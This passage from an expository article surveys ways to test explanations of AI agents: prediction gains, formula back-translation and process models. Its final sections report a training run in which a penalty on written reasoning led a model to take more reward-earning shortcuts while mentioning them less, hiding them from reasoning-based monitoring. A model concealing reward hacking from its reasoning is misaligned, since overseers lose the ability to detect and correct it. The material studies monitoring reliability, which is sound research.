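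The gains also depend on what the reader knows beforehand. The stronger language model gained about half as much as the weaker one because it already predicted well. Most people would guess that a robot charges when its battery is low, so even a true explanation of this could score zero for the invented robot. Normalising the gain corrects for having less room to improve, but when very little room remains, a few lucky predictions can change the score a lot. An analyst can avoid this by including questions where the agent does something unexpected.

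Missing knowledge can also distort the test. In an example that Mayne and colleagues take from earlier work, a model explains its answer that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. To predict the model's answer on whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the reader has to know what the model has learned about the weight of a dollar bill. A wrong prediction may therefore have nothing to do with the explanation. This is one reason Mayne and colleagues kept their new cases close to the originals.

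Even a true explanation may not help. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) studied agents that choose actions using explicit beliefs, goals and preferences, so a program can read the reasons from the agent's design. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card on the way to getting coffee. A full answer to "why did you do that?" lists six reasons, including that a colleague was out of the office, while the answer to "why that card instead of a colleague's?" needs only two. People showed some preference for the shorter answers. But Winikoff found no clear benefit from giving explanations, and in some situations a full explanation was worse than none. The study measured trust and perceived understanding, so it doesn't show whether people could predict what the agents would do.

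### Good predictions from the wrong cause

An explanation can help a reader predict an agent's behaviour and still give the wrong reason for it. For example, candidates D and E for the invented robot lead to equally good predictions unless the test includes questions in which the lamp and the battery imply different actions.

The choice of questions is therefore a compromise. Mayne and colleagues took theirs from real records because artificial changes can produce impossible cases. When they applied an earlier method to breast cancer records, it produced medically inconsistent patients. But features that occur together in real records will often occur together in the test too, which makes it harder to tell which of them the model used.

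Mayne and colleagues also tested whether a model's explanation contains anything an outsider couldn't have written. They replaced each explanation with one written by a model that had given the same answer but came from a different family.

| Model family | Gain from the model's own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
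| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations did better in every family. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The Gemma models don't write out reasoning before they answer, so their advantage can't come from rereading it.

An outsider's explanation produced 88% to 95% as much gain as the model's own. Most of the benefit therefore requires only a good guess at why a model would give that answer, not access to the model's reasoning. The guess may often be right, since models trained on similar text may use similar criteria. But we can't tell from a high score alone whether an explanation reports the agent's reasons or is a well-informed guess.

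### Translating the text back

Another remedy is to translate the text back into a formal object, such as a formula or a list of rules, and compare that object with the original. If the two differ, the text has lost or changed something. This check doesn't require a reader to predict anything.

Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026), in *Evolving Explanations*, do this for symbolic regression, a technique that searches for a short formula to fit a set of data. They also look for the least detailed text that passes:

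1. A language model describes the formula at the lowest of five levels of detail, which gives only the overall trend.
2. A second language model reads the description and writes down the formula it implies.
3. A program evaluates both formulas at 200 points. The text passes if the largest difference is at most 2% of the standard deviation of the data's output.
4. If the text fails, the first model writes a new description at the next level. The levels add the individual terms, their relative size, their interactions and finally a full account of every term.

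In 84% of 250 runs, the procedure produced a text that passed. In the table, R² measures how well the formula fits the data, and the levels run from 0 to 4.

| Data | Parts in the formula | R² of the formula | Runs that passed | Median level needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 9–13 | 0.40–0.45 | 80% | 1 |
| Friedman #1 | 12–17 | 0.70–0.79 | 62% | 2 |
| Friedman #2 | 3 | 0.997 | 100% | 1 |
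| Synthetic polynomial | 7 | 0.990 | 88% | 2 |
| Synthetic trigonometric | 5–17 | 0.12–0.30 | 90% | 1 |

Longer formulas tended to need more detail, but the correlation was only 0.28. On four of the five datasets, the level of detail needed varied more between repeated attempts to explain the same formula than between formulas, so the "least complex text that passes" depends partly on chance.

The test is also easier to pass than it should be. If the first translation fails, the second model gets another attempt, with its wrong formula and an indication of how large the error was, information that doesn't come from the text. Both roles use the same small model, Llama 3 8B, with different instructions, so the two may interpret a vague phrase the same way when a person would read it differently.

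In another respect, the test may be too strict. A text can hardly reproduce a formula to within 2% unless it includes the formula's numbers, so many of the passing texts are probably the formula written out in words. Such a text would be accurate but might not help someone who found the formula hard to read. Mayrhuber and colleagues propose a study with people to test whether the less detailed texts are useful.

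The same procedure could work for an agent whose policy is a short list of rules. For the invented robot, a program could compare the translated rules with candidate D in all four combinations of battery and hands. A large neural network has no such list, so the analyst would have to compare the text with a surrogate. Passing would then show only that the text matches the surrogate, which may itself match the network poorly. For the trigonometric data, for example, 90% of the texts accurately described formulas that fitted the data badly.

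### Text written from a scored model

Scores for a model don't automatically apply to a text based on it. In *M2-PALE*, Qian and colleagues put their process models of checkers-playing agents into a prompt for GPT-5. They ask GPT-5 to explain why the agent recommends a move, why it rejects an alternative, and what strategy it would follow in future situations. They also require every statement to follow logically from the process model.

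The replay fitness in *M2-PALE* measures the process models, so it would stay the same if GPT-5 left out a branch, misread a loop or added a plausible strategy that the process models don't contain. The requirement in the prompt instructs GPT-5 but doesn't check what it writes.

A poor process model can also make an honest answer impossible. A flower model, for example, contains no reason for rejecting any move, so GPT-5 can answer the question about rejected alternatives only by taking a reason from elsewhere, such as its general knowledge of checkers.

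Qian and colleagues use process models partly because they find that other language-model explanations of agents rely on matching situations to actions. They argue that such explanations are often superficial and don't account for causes or long-term strategy. A process model records longer sequences of moves, but the order of the moves is not evidence of what caused them.

An analyst who scores both steps can at least limit the total error. If the text and the model each name one action per situation, then over the same set of situations:

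text's disagreement with the agent ≤ text's disagreement with the model + model's disagreement with the agent

For example, if the text is wrong about the model in 5% of situations and the model is wrong about the agent in 1%, the text is wrong about the agent in at most 6%. The 1% figure alone doesn't limit how often the text is wrong about the agent.

### An agent's written reasoning

Many language-model agents write out their reasoning before they act, and people often read it as an explanation of the action. Hong and Roth, like Chen and colleagues, found that this reasoning had no clear advantage over an account written afterwards as an aid to prediction, although it seems more trustworthy because the agent can use it in deciding. Mayne and colleagues found that both written reasoning and a model's other explanations help readers predict the model.

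A common way to test written reasoning is to plant a hint in a question and see whether a model that uses the hint admits it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) takes this approach. Mayne and colleagues object that newer models are influenced by such hints less often, which leaves fewer and fewer cases to measure. When a model ignores the hint, the test can't show whether it would have admitted using it.

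Training can also change what the reasoning reveals. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. A shortcut here is a way to earn reward without doing the task as intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives these results for the run:

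| What Google measured | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking when it was growing. If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, the number not mentioned in the reasoning roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1). Most shortcuts were still mentioned at the end, so the reasoning had become less informative but not useless.

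This was one small run and not part of any production model. But in a comparable run that excluded the reasoning from the penalty, the amount the model wrote about shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall. Cheng (2026) quotes these results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* and notes that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. A model with that ability could presumably learn to leave things out more easily.

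Mayne and colleagues suggest that developers could train models to increase the normalised gain. Unlike Google's accidental penalty, this would reduce a model's reward when it omitted a reason that readers needed for their predictions. But the training would cover only the situations that developers tested, and a model might learn to explain itself well only there. Mayne and colleagues also used tasks where models had no clear motive to misreport their reasons, and they leave open whether their results apply to models that do have one.
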